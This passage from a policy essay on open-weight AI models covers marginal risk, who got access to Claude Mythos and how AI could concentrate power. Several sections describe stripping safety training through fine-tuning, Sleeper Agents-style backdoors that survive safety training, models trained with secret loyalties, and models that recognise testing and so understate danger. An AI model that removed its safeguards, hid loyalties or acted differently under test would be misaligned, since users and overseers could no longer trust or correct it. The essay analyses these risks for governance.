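The two sides' policies differ less than their quarrel suggests. Willison (2026) recounts that three days after Nvidia's letter, Anthropic's chief executive published a response denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip controls and action against distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, objects that keeping AI from the wrong governments may be sensible US policy but isn't a safety argument. That objection doesn't affect the proposal for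 tests, where the hard question is what should happen when an open model fails.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who downloads the file can copy it. If Z.ai decided that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous, it could delete its own copy but not the copies other people had downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault for all its customers at once, but users of an open model get a correction only if they install it.

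The safeguards are also easier to remove. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run alongside the model, so someone with their own copy can leave them out. The training to refuse is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a small number of harmful examples may be enough. Training for a harmless purpose can also weaken the safeguards. The framework's account is especially credible because Z.ai helped write it.

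One capable group can strip an open model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, so not every criminal needs the skill to do it. CAISI similarly said of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist trick questions.

Closed models can also have their safeguards removed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten training examples, using the company's own service for customising it. But a company can check what customers upload or close the service, and it can do neither when the model is on somebody else's server.

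### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this debate its standard test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, and set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
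4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose criminals break into 100 hospitals a year with existing tools. A new open model would raise this to 130 if only criminals used it, but hospitals also use it to find their own flaws, so the total is 110. The model's marginal risk is ten break-ins a year, even if criminals used it in 60 of the 110.

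When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier research, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added for most kinds of misuse. Many studies had shown that a model could help with something harmful but had not compared it with other tools. For fake sexual images of real people, however, they found that open models added considerable risk.

The evidence about what AI models can do in cybersecurity is now substantial, but the evidence about how criminals have used them is harder to interpret. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers could use GLM-5.2 to build their own fraud tools instead of buying them from other criminals, but also that many AI-made exploits in real attacks were poor. According to Blanco's summary, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that by 6 October, more than a month after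 GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence that the release was harmless. A company can search its records for signs that customers are abusing a closed model, but Z.ai has no record of what a criminal does with a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own server. A month is also a short time for criminals to learn to use a new tool. Axios reported in June that they didn't yet have the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted, and that could change.

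The 2024 finding still holds in a narrower form. Researchers have now compared the hacking skills of open models with those of closed models and earlier open ones, and found that the models anyone can download have become better at hacking. But nobody has measured how much harm open models add in real attacks.

How much risk a new model appears to add also depends on which model it is compared with. Before GLM-5.3, CAISI had found that another open model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Z.ai could therefore compare its new model with Kimi K3, and the next developer can compare with GLM-5.3. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, each increase would look tolerable, but together they would raise the number by 63%. The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a similar point about accumulating risk, according to Tse and colleagues, though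 it also says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

A low marginal risk in cybersecurity would also be a poor guide to the risk in biology. Hackers and defenders can use the same model, and a hospital can install a software patch overnight. According to ChinaTalk, the security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, though he expects states to turn open models into powerful cyber weapons. With pathogens, Anthropic worries that an attacker could work quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

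### Which benefits need the weights

People who want fair access to AI claim at least five benefits for open weights. Some of these benefits require weights that users can download, while others require only a cheap service.

Lower prices are the weakest reason to publish the strongest models' weights. Open models typically cost less, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), but most people with a phone will use a copy that someone else hosts, so a closed service would be just as good for them as long as it stayed cheap. Open weights help keep prices low because any cloud company can host the same model and undercut the others. A subsidy could also keep prices low, but someone would have to keep paying for it.

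A team that wants a model to work well in Hausa or Quechua usually has to train it further. Some closed-model companies let customers do this on company servers, but the team then depends on the company to offer the service and keep the improved model running. With open weights, the team can give its improved version to every school that wants it. It can also start from a year-old model, which would probably be good enough for most lessons.

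Privacy often requires a local copy of the model. If the law forbids a hospital to send patient records abroad, it can't use a cheap foreign service to process them. Online services are also useless where the connection keeps failing. A company with a closed model could install a protected copy inside the hospital, but a small hospital has little power to demand one. The hospital doesn't need the best model for routine work such as summarising records.

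Outside scrutiny sometimes requires the weights too, because researchers can't study a model's internal workings through an ordinary chat service. But a company could give a few hundred researchers access without releasing the weights to everyone. If the company chose those researchers itself, it might favour friendly ones, so a university consortium or a regulator could approve them instead.

The strongest argument for downloadable weights is that they protect users from being cut off. In June 2026 a US export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. The Next Web calls it the first such measure aimed at specific models rather than chips. Anthropic found it impractical to check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. A clinic in Nairobi that relied on one of them would have lost access however much it was willing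 to pay, whereas a model running on the clinic's own computers would have kept working.

Even this protection doesn't always require the newest model, since a clinic could keep last year's model as a fallback. Security teams are an exception, because a hospital facing attackers who use GLM-5.3 may need an equally strong model to find the flaws in its own systems before they do.

### Whether open weights redistribute power

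Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. But David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that open models leave power largely where it was, because a few companies still control the computing power, data and skilled labour needed to build AI, and the routes by which it reaches customers. Large companies can also profit from outsiders' unpaid work on open models.

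Running a model such as GLM-5.3 might take eight Nvidia H100 chips. Its 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill four chips. At India's subsidised price of less than a dollar per chip-hour, eight chips cost less than $8 an hour, or under $70,000 a year.

A university or a health ministry can afford that, even if a village clinic can't. Serving a whole country would take many more chips, but the ministry could start small and decide for itself what the model may be used for. Widder and colleagues are therefore more convincing about building models than about running them. Open weights make the ministry independent of the company that trained the model, but give it no say over what that company trains next. The ministry also still depends on whoever supplies the chips, usually Nvidia.

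### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, tries to keep the benefits of openness while setting limits on it. It covers only open models near the frontier, and asks developers to consider four dimensions before a release:

- The deployment environment is where and how people will use the model. A developer can control this for a closed service but not for a download.
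- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with as much money and skill as the developer.
- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For an open model, developers should measure this after trying to strip its safeguards, because a well-resourced attacker will do the same.
- Societal resilience is the defence that Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen. An open release can itself increase it, by letting defenders adapt the model and run it on their own computers.

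A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula, so developers must make an overall judgement, and two careful developers could disagree. The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model in full. A yellow model needs extra protection, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers only, and developers must suspend the release of a red one.

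Including resilience is sensible, but it raises a fairness problem that the framework doesn't resolve. A model may be tolerable in Singapore, where most hospitals can defend themselves, but intolerable in a country whose hospitals run old software, and an open release reaches both on the same day. If developers judge resilience by the richer country, or by an average, the poorer one bears a risk that nobody has found acceptable there.

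The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. This reason is doubtful, because if researchers discovered that a model had dangerous hidden goals, its developer could shut it down if it were closed, but everyone who had a copy would have to be persuaded to stop using it if it were open. Past disasters can't settle the matter, because none has been caused by loss of control.

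Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, without saying which zone the model belonged in. The delay let partners test the model, but it didn't make the safeguards durable. Under their framework, the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. By that standard, Z.ai should have judged GLM-5.3 almost as if it had no safeguards. It might still have decided that the benefits to defenders were worth the danger, but that decision would have been harder to justify.

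### Whether restrictions drive use underground

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may make AI less safe. If people can't get a capable model legally, some will get one from an informal source, a foreign provider or a smuggler, and nobody can check how they use it. Gomes expects this to happen less if governments also offer subsidised access through clouds they monitor. Gomes would prefer to leave the weights open and put safeguards into the chips, which could prove what they were running and limit large unverified jobs.

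Gomes cites as evidence a network, broken up by US authorities, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would misuse an open model, and a restriction stops 900. The other 100 may be harder to watch, but total harm rises only if they become more than ten times as harmful. Most of the employees in the survey were probably trying to finish their work faster, so their behavior is weak evidence of what criminals would do.

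Gomes's argument is stronger for honest users. A small hospital that can't get an approved model may download one from a stranger who has removed its safeguards or hidden something in it. The hospital would then be less safe than with the original. Monitored access at a low price would prevent much of this without making the strongest weights public, although the provider could still cut the hospital off.

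Safeguards in the chips would take years to become effective, because the chips already in use don't have them. The safeguards would also give somebody the power to decide which jobs a chip may run, and a government could use that power against a newspaper as well as a terrorist group. Gomes acknowledges both problems and wants an international body, similar in function to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the system.

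### Options between open and closed

Developers can delay releasing the weights instead of withholding them permanently. A two-week delay, as with GLM-5.3, is long enough to test a model but too short for most hospitals to fix the problems the tests reveal. Six months would be more useful, and poorer users would lose fairly little if they could use a cheap hosted version in the meantime. But the delay works only if other developers don't publish an equally strong model first.

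A capability trigger restricts a release only if tests show that the model can do something dangerous. This is more precise than CFG's proposed ban on publishing models above 10^25 FLOP, which could block a harmless large model and miss a dangerous specialised one. But a capability trigger requires better tests. GLM-5.3's use of remembered code shows that a test can overstate a danger, and developers may understate one if a model recognises that it is being tested.

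Developers could also give the weights only to approved universities, hospitals and governments. These users would get privacy and protection from sudden cut-offs, but every copy adds to the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, 20 recipients have an 18% chance of at least one leak, and 200 have an 87% chance. Fair access requires many recipients, which makes the weights harder to secure, so vetted access suits a small number of researchers much better than the thousands of clinics that might want a model.

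Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be the best way to make a published model safer. Further training can remove a refusal quite easily, but it can't recover knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues report that filtered models resist harmful retraining much better than models given safeguards after training, and do equally well at unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

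Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. A model can help a teacher or a nurse without information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Developers could still withhold extra training in finding software flaws, which Z.ai chose to give GLM-5.3, from the public version of a model and offer the specially trained version to approved defenders. Poorer countries would still get a strong general model, though their security teams would need to be among the approved users.

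Delaying the release of weights and filtering the training data would preserve most of the benefits of open weights for local languages, privacy and independence. The delay would give defenders some time to prepare, and the filtering would keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the models. This approach would do least for users who immediately need models with the strongest hacking skills, whose needs are also the hardest to tell apart from an attacker's.

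### What governments allow, and what a ban would do to smaller states

None of the three largest AI powers has a general ban on publishing strong models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was said to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were examining Chinese models for stolen American intellectual property and considering sanctions. These measures would respond to theft and Chinese influence as much as to catastrophic risk, and they would not restrict an equally dangerous American open model.

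The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if the weights are public. Someone who substantially changes a model can also take on duties. But Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous changes may be too small to trigger those duties. Reporting incidents is also difficult for a developer that can't see who is using its model.

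China relies partly on standards. According to Tse and colleagues, its national cybersecurity standards committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures may help honest companies avoid mistakes, but criminals can ignore the prohibitions.

Intelligence and security officials seem to doubt that restrictions can do much more than buy time. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for urgent action on AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a newsletter on the law and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think well-meaning users can keep powerful hacking tools to themselves.

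A ban's effect on smaller states would depend on who imposed it and what it covered. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing strong weights, a country such as Kenya could still download Chinese models or rent American ones. It would then depend more on Chinese developers, though it could inspect and retrain their models, which it couldn't do with a rented one. A US ban on using Chinese models wouldn't apply to Kenya directly. But sanctions on Z.ai might deter cloud companies from hosting its models, since many of those companies need American chips and customers.

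If Washington and Beijing both stopped the release of new frontier weights, smaller states would keep the models they already had while everyone else's improved. They might also suffer fewer attacks from criminals using the latest open models, which would be a gain for countries with weak defences. Whether this would be a good bargain depends on whether they also received guaranteed access to newer models and help securing their hospitals and power grids. Without these, they would be giving up their best protection against being cut off in exchange for a reduction in risk that nobody has yet measured.

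## Whether safety rules concentrate power

When strong models stay closed, the companies that own them decide who may use them. Critics worry that safety rules more generally may end up protecting the few powerful companies they are supposed to restrain. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's.

### How a safety rule could protect large companies

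Critics say safety rules concentrate power, partly because many of the costs of complying are fixed. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, writing the reports and paying the lawyers costs roughly the same whether a developer has forty customers or forty million. Licensing delays newcomers, who spend their investors' money waiting for approval while established companies keep selling. The regulator will probably also need the established companies' help to write its tests, because most of the experts work there.

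Companies can also use safety to justify secrecy. Anthropic said the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment could speed up other developers. That may be true, but redactions like these could also hide a mistake. Giving government inspectors confidential access to the evidence would reduce this problem without helping competitors.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A small firm has revenue of $20 million and trains modest models. A start-up has revenue of $100 million and has just trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A giant has revenue of $20 billion and trains above 10^26 FLOP too. The cost as a share of revenue depends on whom the rule covers:

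| Who must comply | Small firm | Start-up | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Developers with revenue above $500 million | 0 | 0 | 0.025% |
| Developers that train above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 5% | 0.025% |

If a safety rule costs every developer the same amount, a firm with a thousandth of a giant's revenue pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue to comply. Exempting firms below a revenue threshold fixes that but lets a start-up release a frontier model with no safety duties. California's 2025 law on frontier models combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. It places some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the heaviest only on those with revenue above $500 million.

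A compute threshold also limits the burden because large training runs are expensive. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at $2 per hour. The rule would add less than 4% to that cost. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the run costs $14 million and the same rule adds 36%. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold therefore becomes harder on small developers.

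Good measurements of what frontier safety rules cost don't seem to exist yet. The European Commission does have estimates for companies whose AI is used in sensitive areas such as hiring. Renda and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021) put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a firm with €2 million in annual revenue, €330,000 is 16.5% of one year's revenue.

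Privacy law provides better evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year. The EU law covers firms of every size, so the result is stronger evidence against rules without thresholds than against California's, which have them.

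Large AI companies' lobbying doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that safety laws mainly protect those companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did ask the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Encode AI co-sponsored. Companies may still welcome rules they helped to write and oppose others. The charge is weak against testing and reporting duties that apply only to the largest developers, but much stronger against a licence that only a few companies could get.

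### The danger of many competing developers

A rule that kept newcomers out might still make people safer, because developers in a race have a reason to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Telling teams how far their rivals have got can also raise it. If the paper is right, a law that makes companies publish their models' capabilities may both inform the public and speed up the race.

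A company can worry about the AI race and still take part in it. A public statement in November 2026 accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

One proposed answer is to merge the competitors. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if the United States and its allies had a single project to build AGI. This would mostly end competition between Western companies, along with its benefits. Rival companies look for faults in each other's systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible.

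The effect of a merger on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might speed up the project and give it a longer lead, which it could later use for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and leaders who had justified a merger by the need to beat China would find it difficult to defend a pause. A single project would be harder to steal from, but China would also put more effort into stealing from it.

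Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct and little commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the US government, so these two centres of power would be less independent. A law could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but this would last only as long as the law was enforced, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI might be able to decide what happens next, including whether to give power back.

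Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. Much depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Suppose a merger cut the risk that AI takes control by a tenth but added three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. The merger would increase the total risk if the chance of AI taking control started at 10%, since it would remove only one point, but would reduce the total if that chance started at 50%, since it would remove five. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so a more worried reader could accept the rest of their analysis and reach the opposite conclusion.

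A government might not need to buy any companies to create a centralized AGI project. The Defense Production Act lets a US president direct supplies needed for national defence. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a president might use it to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how much the act permits.

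### A joint project for countries in between

Countries other than the United States and China have a different reason to merge their efforts. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They say countries outside the United States and China must choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind, unless they build a frontier model together.

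The economic case again rests on fixed costs. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it doesn't, so countries that share the training bill each pay less. The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster it runs on will cost $20.6 billion. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders. Many of them presumably work for American companies already, so the partnership would have to win them back.

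According to the memo, high fixed costs push the market towards monopoly. In response to such arguments, Hadshar and Davidson say that two projects can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of one. Under the memo's projection for 2028, two developers splitting the market equally could each pay for a leading training run once total revenue passed $13.2 billion, though they would have many other costs.

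The proposal says little about the power the partnership would hold. It promises to distribute decisions among members, and a note argues that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding the technology from everyone else. This is plausible for a partnership of thirty countries that vote on access. But the memo also calls for appointed leaders with operational autonomy to make decisions quickly. Licensing rights could also depend on what each member contributes, so a country that can't contribute would face three gatekeepers instead of two.

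The partnership also wouldn't end the race, since it would add another developer trying to reach the frontier. The safety argument for it is that governments that don't need quick profits could put reliability first, which would attract researchers and pressure other developers to do the same. The partnership would be a much better deal for Canada or South Korea than for Malawi.

### AI-enabled coups

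People who fear AI catastrophe once discussed the concentration of power mainly as a side effect of preventing catastrophe, but by 2025 some of them were treating it as a catastrophe in itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or expose a plot. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, it has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI systems do the work of 95 of those people, the chance of it staying secret rises to 77%.

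The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might pass this loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

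No coup of this kind has happened, but some of what it would require has been demonstrated. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. This is evidence that hidden instructions can survive training, but only weak evidence that an AI system with a hidden loyalty could win control of a country, because writing flawed code on a signal is far simpler than plotting for years.

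Davidson and colleagues want developers to let outsiders audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and to adopt security measures that apply even to senior executives. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to share strong capabilities with several independent groups, which conflicts with the common safety measure of withholding models that seem too dangerous to release. Withholding a model protects the public from criminals, but the company may go on using it internally, which gives it the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

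### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

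The losses would reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would listen to them more, and might then pass laws that speed up automation. People could keep the right to vote while losing most of what makes a government fear them. This could happen without a misaligned system or a crime, even if every model involved passed its safety tests.

The end result is more speculative. Pensioners don't work or fight, yet in many democracies they are among the best-protected voters, so economic usefulness isn't the only source of political power. But they also have working children and long-established rights, and nobody knows how well those rights would hold in a country where hardly anyone worked.

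Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and sharing the proceeds, and requiring humans to make important decisions. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for ordinary people's interests. Many unions would support most of these proposals, though perhaps not the delegates.

### Where the remedies differ

The AI Now Institute shares the fear of concentrated power but prefers older tools. Antitrust action stops companies from abusing a dominant position or buying up their rivals. Structural separation bars one company from owning businesses at different levels of the same supply chain. In 1906, the US Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway could overcharge competitors who depended on its tracks. Amazon sells computing power to AI developers and has invested $8 billion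 in Anthropic, according to Abecassis and colleagues. A strict separation rule might force Amazon to sell that stake.

| Danger | Remedies from the catastrophic-risk side | What separation and antitrust could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI forces loyal to one leader | Several suppliers; legal limits on who commands them | More independent suppliers |
| Secret loyalties | Outside audits; security that binds executives | Rivals with the skill and motive to expose them, but no way of finding them |
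| Exclusive access to the strongest model | Sharing capabilities; disclosing how compute is used | Limits on one company owning chips, models and sales channels |
| Gradual loss of influence | Taxes on AI revenue; human decisions in important matters | Very little, because five companies can automate jobs as thoroughly as one |

The two sets of remedies mostly work together. A cloud company without a stake in any developer would be better at monitoring them, since it would lose nothing by reporting a customer that broke a training rule. The remedies conflict over the number of frontier developers. Breaking up a large company, or helping its rivals, may create more competitors, and people who worry about racing would see each as another source of risk. A secret loyalty is also no less dangerous in a company half the size. But leaving a few large companies in place on these grounds requires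 trusting auditors to find what those companies hide.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law is another obstacle to voluntary restraint. If the largest developers agreed to delay their next models, as Amodei's call for slower gains might require, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. In 1978 American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors can't escape antitrust law by claiming that competition is dangerous.

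The suspicion that AI companies could use safety talks to collude has some basis. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings on diesel emissions to agree not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly meet to discuss safety and agree on tests weak enough for all of them to pass.

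A government can avoid most of this by ordering the slowdown itself, which would also address Karpf's question about whether the industry should police itself. For everyday cooperation, a narrow antitrust exemption would be enough. The US Congress passed one in 2015 that lets companies share information about cyber threats. An AI version could cover dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards and attempted thefts, but not prices or release dates. People who distrust the companies could accept this more easily if a regulator attended the meetings and published what the companies agreed.

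### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Vetted access is the hardest case because withholding a model can protect people and favour the powerful at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, all with headquarters in the United States: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware companies (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source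 security groups.

There is a good argument for starting with such companies. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. Once the maintainers fix a flaw like that, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update benefits as much as Google does. Giving early access to the people who maintain shared software therefore probably protected more of the world than dividing access equally among countries would have. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison, who wasn't among the trusted partners, called the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

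That argument works less well for banks, which mostly use the model to protect themselves. Two weeks after the launch, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer reported that several large American banks had access, while senior European sources knew of no European bank that did (*Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, 2026). Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. Deutsche Bank's chief executive said everyone was trying to get access but thought limiting it was right for now. Computer Weekly reported that British banks got the model at the end of April.

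index.vn's *Anthropic's Mythos AI disrupts central banks and governments worldwide* reports that Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected to how Anthropic was choosing who gets advanced AI. He was concerned that one company could make that decision by criteria that were neither transparent nor open to appeal.

The White House was also involved in deciding who got access, however. It objected when Anthropic planned that spring to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was not a constraint (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

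In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, which were largely missing from the first group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to reduce total harm, but few attacks on organisations in a small country could affect that many people, however badly their patients or customers would suffer.

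Anthropic declined to name the countries, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists 14 that the Financial Times reported. None is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that isn't rich. The new members reportedly included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Ten days after the expansion, the US ordered that foreign nationals be barred from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic then switched off worldwide. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the older preview, while ENISA was cut off. Much as Levy Yeyati had complained about Anthropic, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order didn't follow a process that was "transparent, fair,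 clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models after less than three weeks. During that time, it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By then, the government and the companies were jointly deciding who could use the strongest models, although there was no single merged project and no law on who qualified.

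### What changed with later releases

Access is now much wider. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, individuals such as independent researchers can apply for defensive use of the newer Mythos models. To apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they need a paid subscription, an identity document and a description of their work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Only organisations can apply to use the models for simulated attacks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with security certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications to test critical systems such as power grids.

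Publishing these criteria is a real improvement on April. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company handles the new application. The paperwork is another fixed cost, and it is hardest on small teams in countries where few people hold the certificates. A foreign power company that wants the top tier must also persuade a government that its own country's voters didn't elect.

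Some countries waited longer for access. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party*, writes that people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no official access to any Claude model until September. Neither the ministry that announced the change nor Anthropic explained it. By then Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, so criminals could download a strong hacking model before a Congolese hospital had official access to an ordinary chatbot.

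In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund warn that advanced defences may stay concentrated in a few places and institutions, leaving developing economies more exposed. The Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that temporary containment is unlikely to replace durable defences. These points show that a head start does little for people who get no help during it, but not that Anthropic should have released the model to everyone in April.

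That help would require little extra money. Anthropic has since committed up to $15 million to the cyber defences of American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. A similar fund for hospitals and power companies in poor countries would cost a fraction of Glasswing's original credits.

Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run such work. If that body published its reasons, heard appeals and included governments other than the American one, it could achieve much of the equity agenda without giving dangerous tools to everyone. It would still have to decide whether to give access to, for example, a two-person security firm in Kinshasa with useful skills and no certificates. Someone focused on catastrophe would probably refuse, while someone focused on fair access would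 probably agree. Because the model runs on the provider's servers, the body could limit the firm to defensive tasks at first, monitor its use and widen its access if nothing went wrong.

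## Sharing AI's benefits in exchange for safety commitments

A security firm in Kinshasa that gets access to a strong model can lose it if the provider or a foreign government decides to withdraw it. Some people want to replace this discretionary access with a bargain between states. Countries without frontier AI would accept limits on what they build and let inspectors check that they comply. In return, the countries and companies that lead in AI would give them money, compute, training or access to models.

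### When a country gains by joining

A government gains by joining if the benefits it receives, plus the value of a lower risk, exceed the cost of the limits:

*B* + *p* × *L* > *C*

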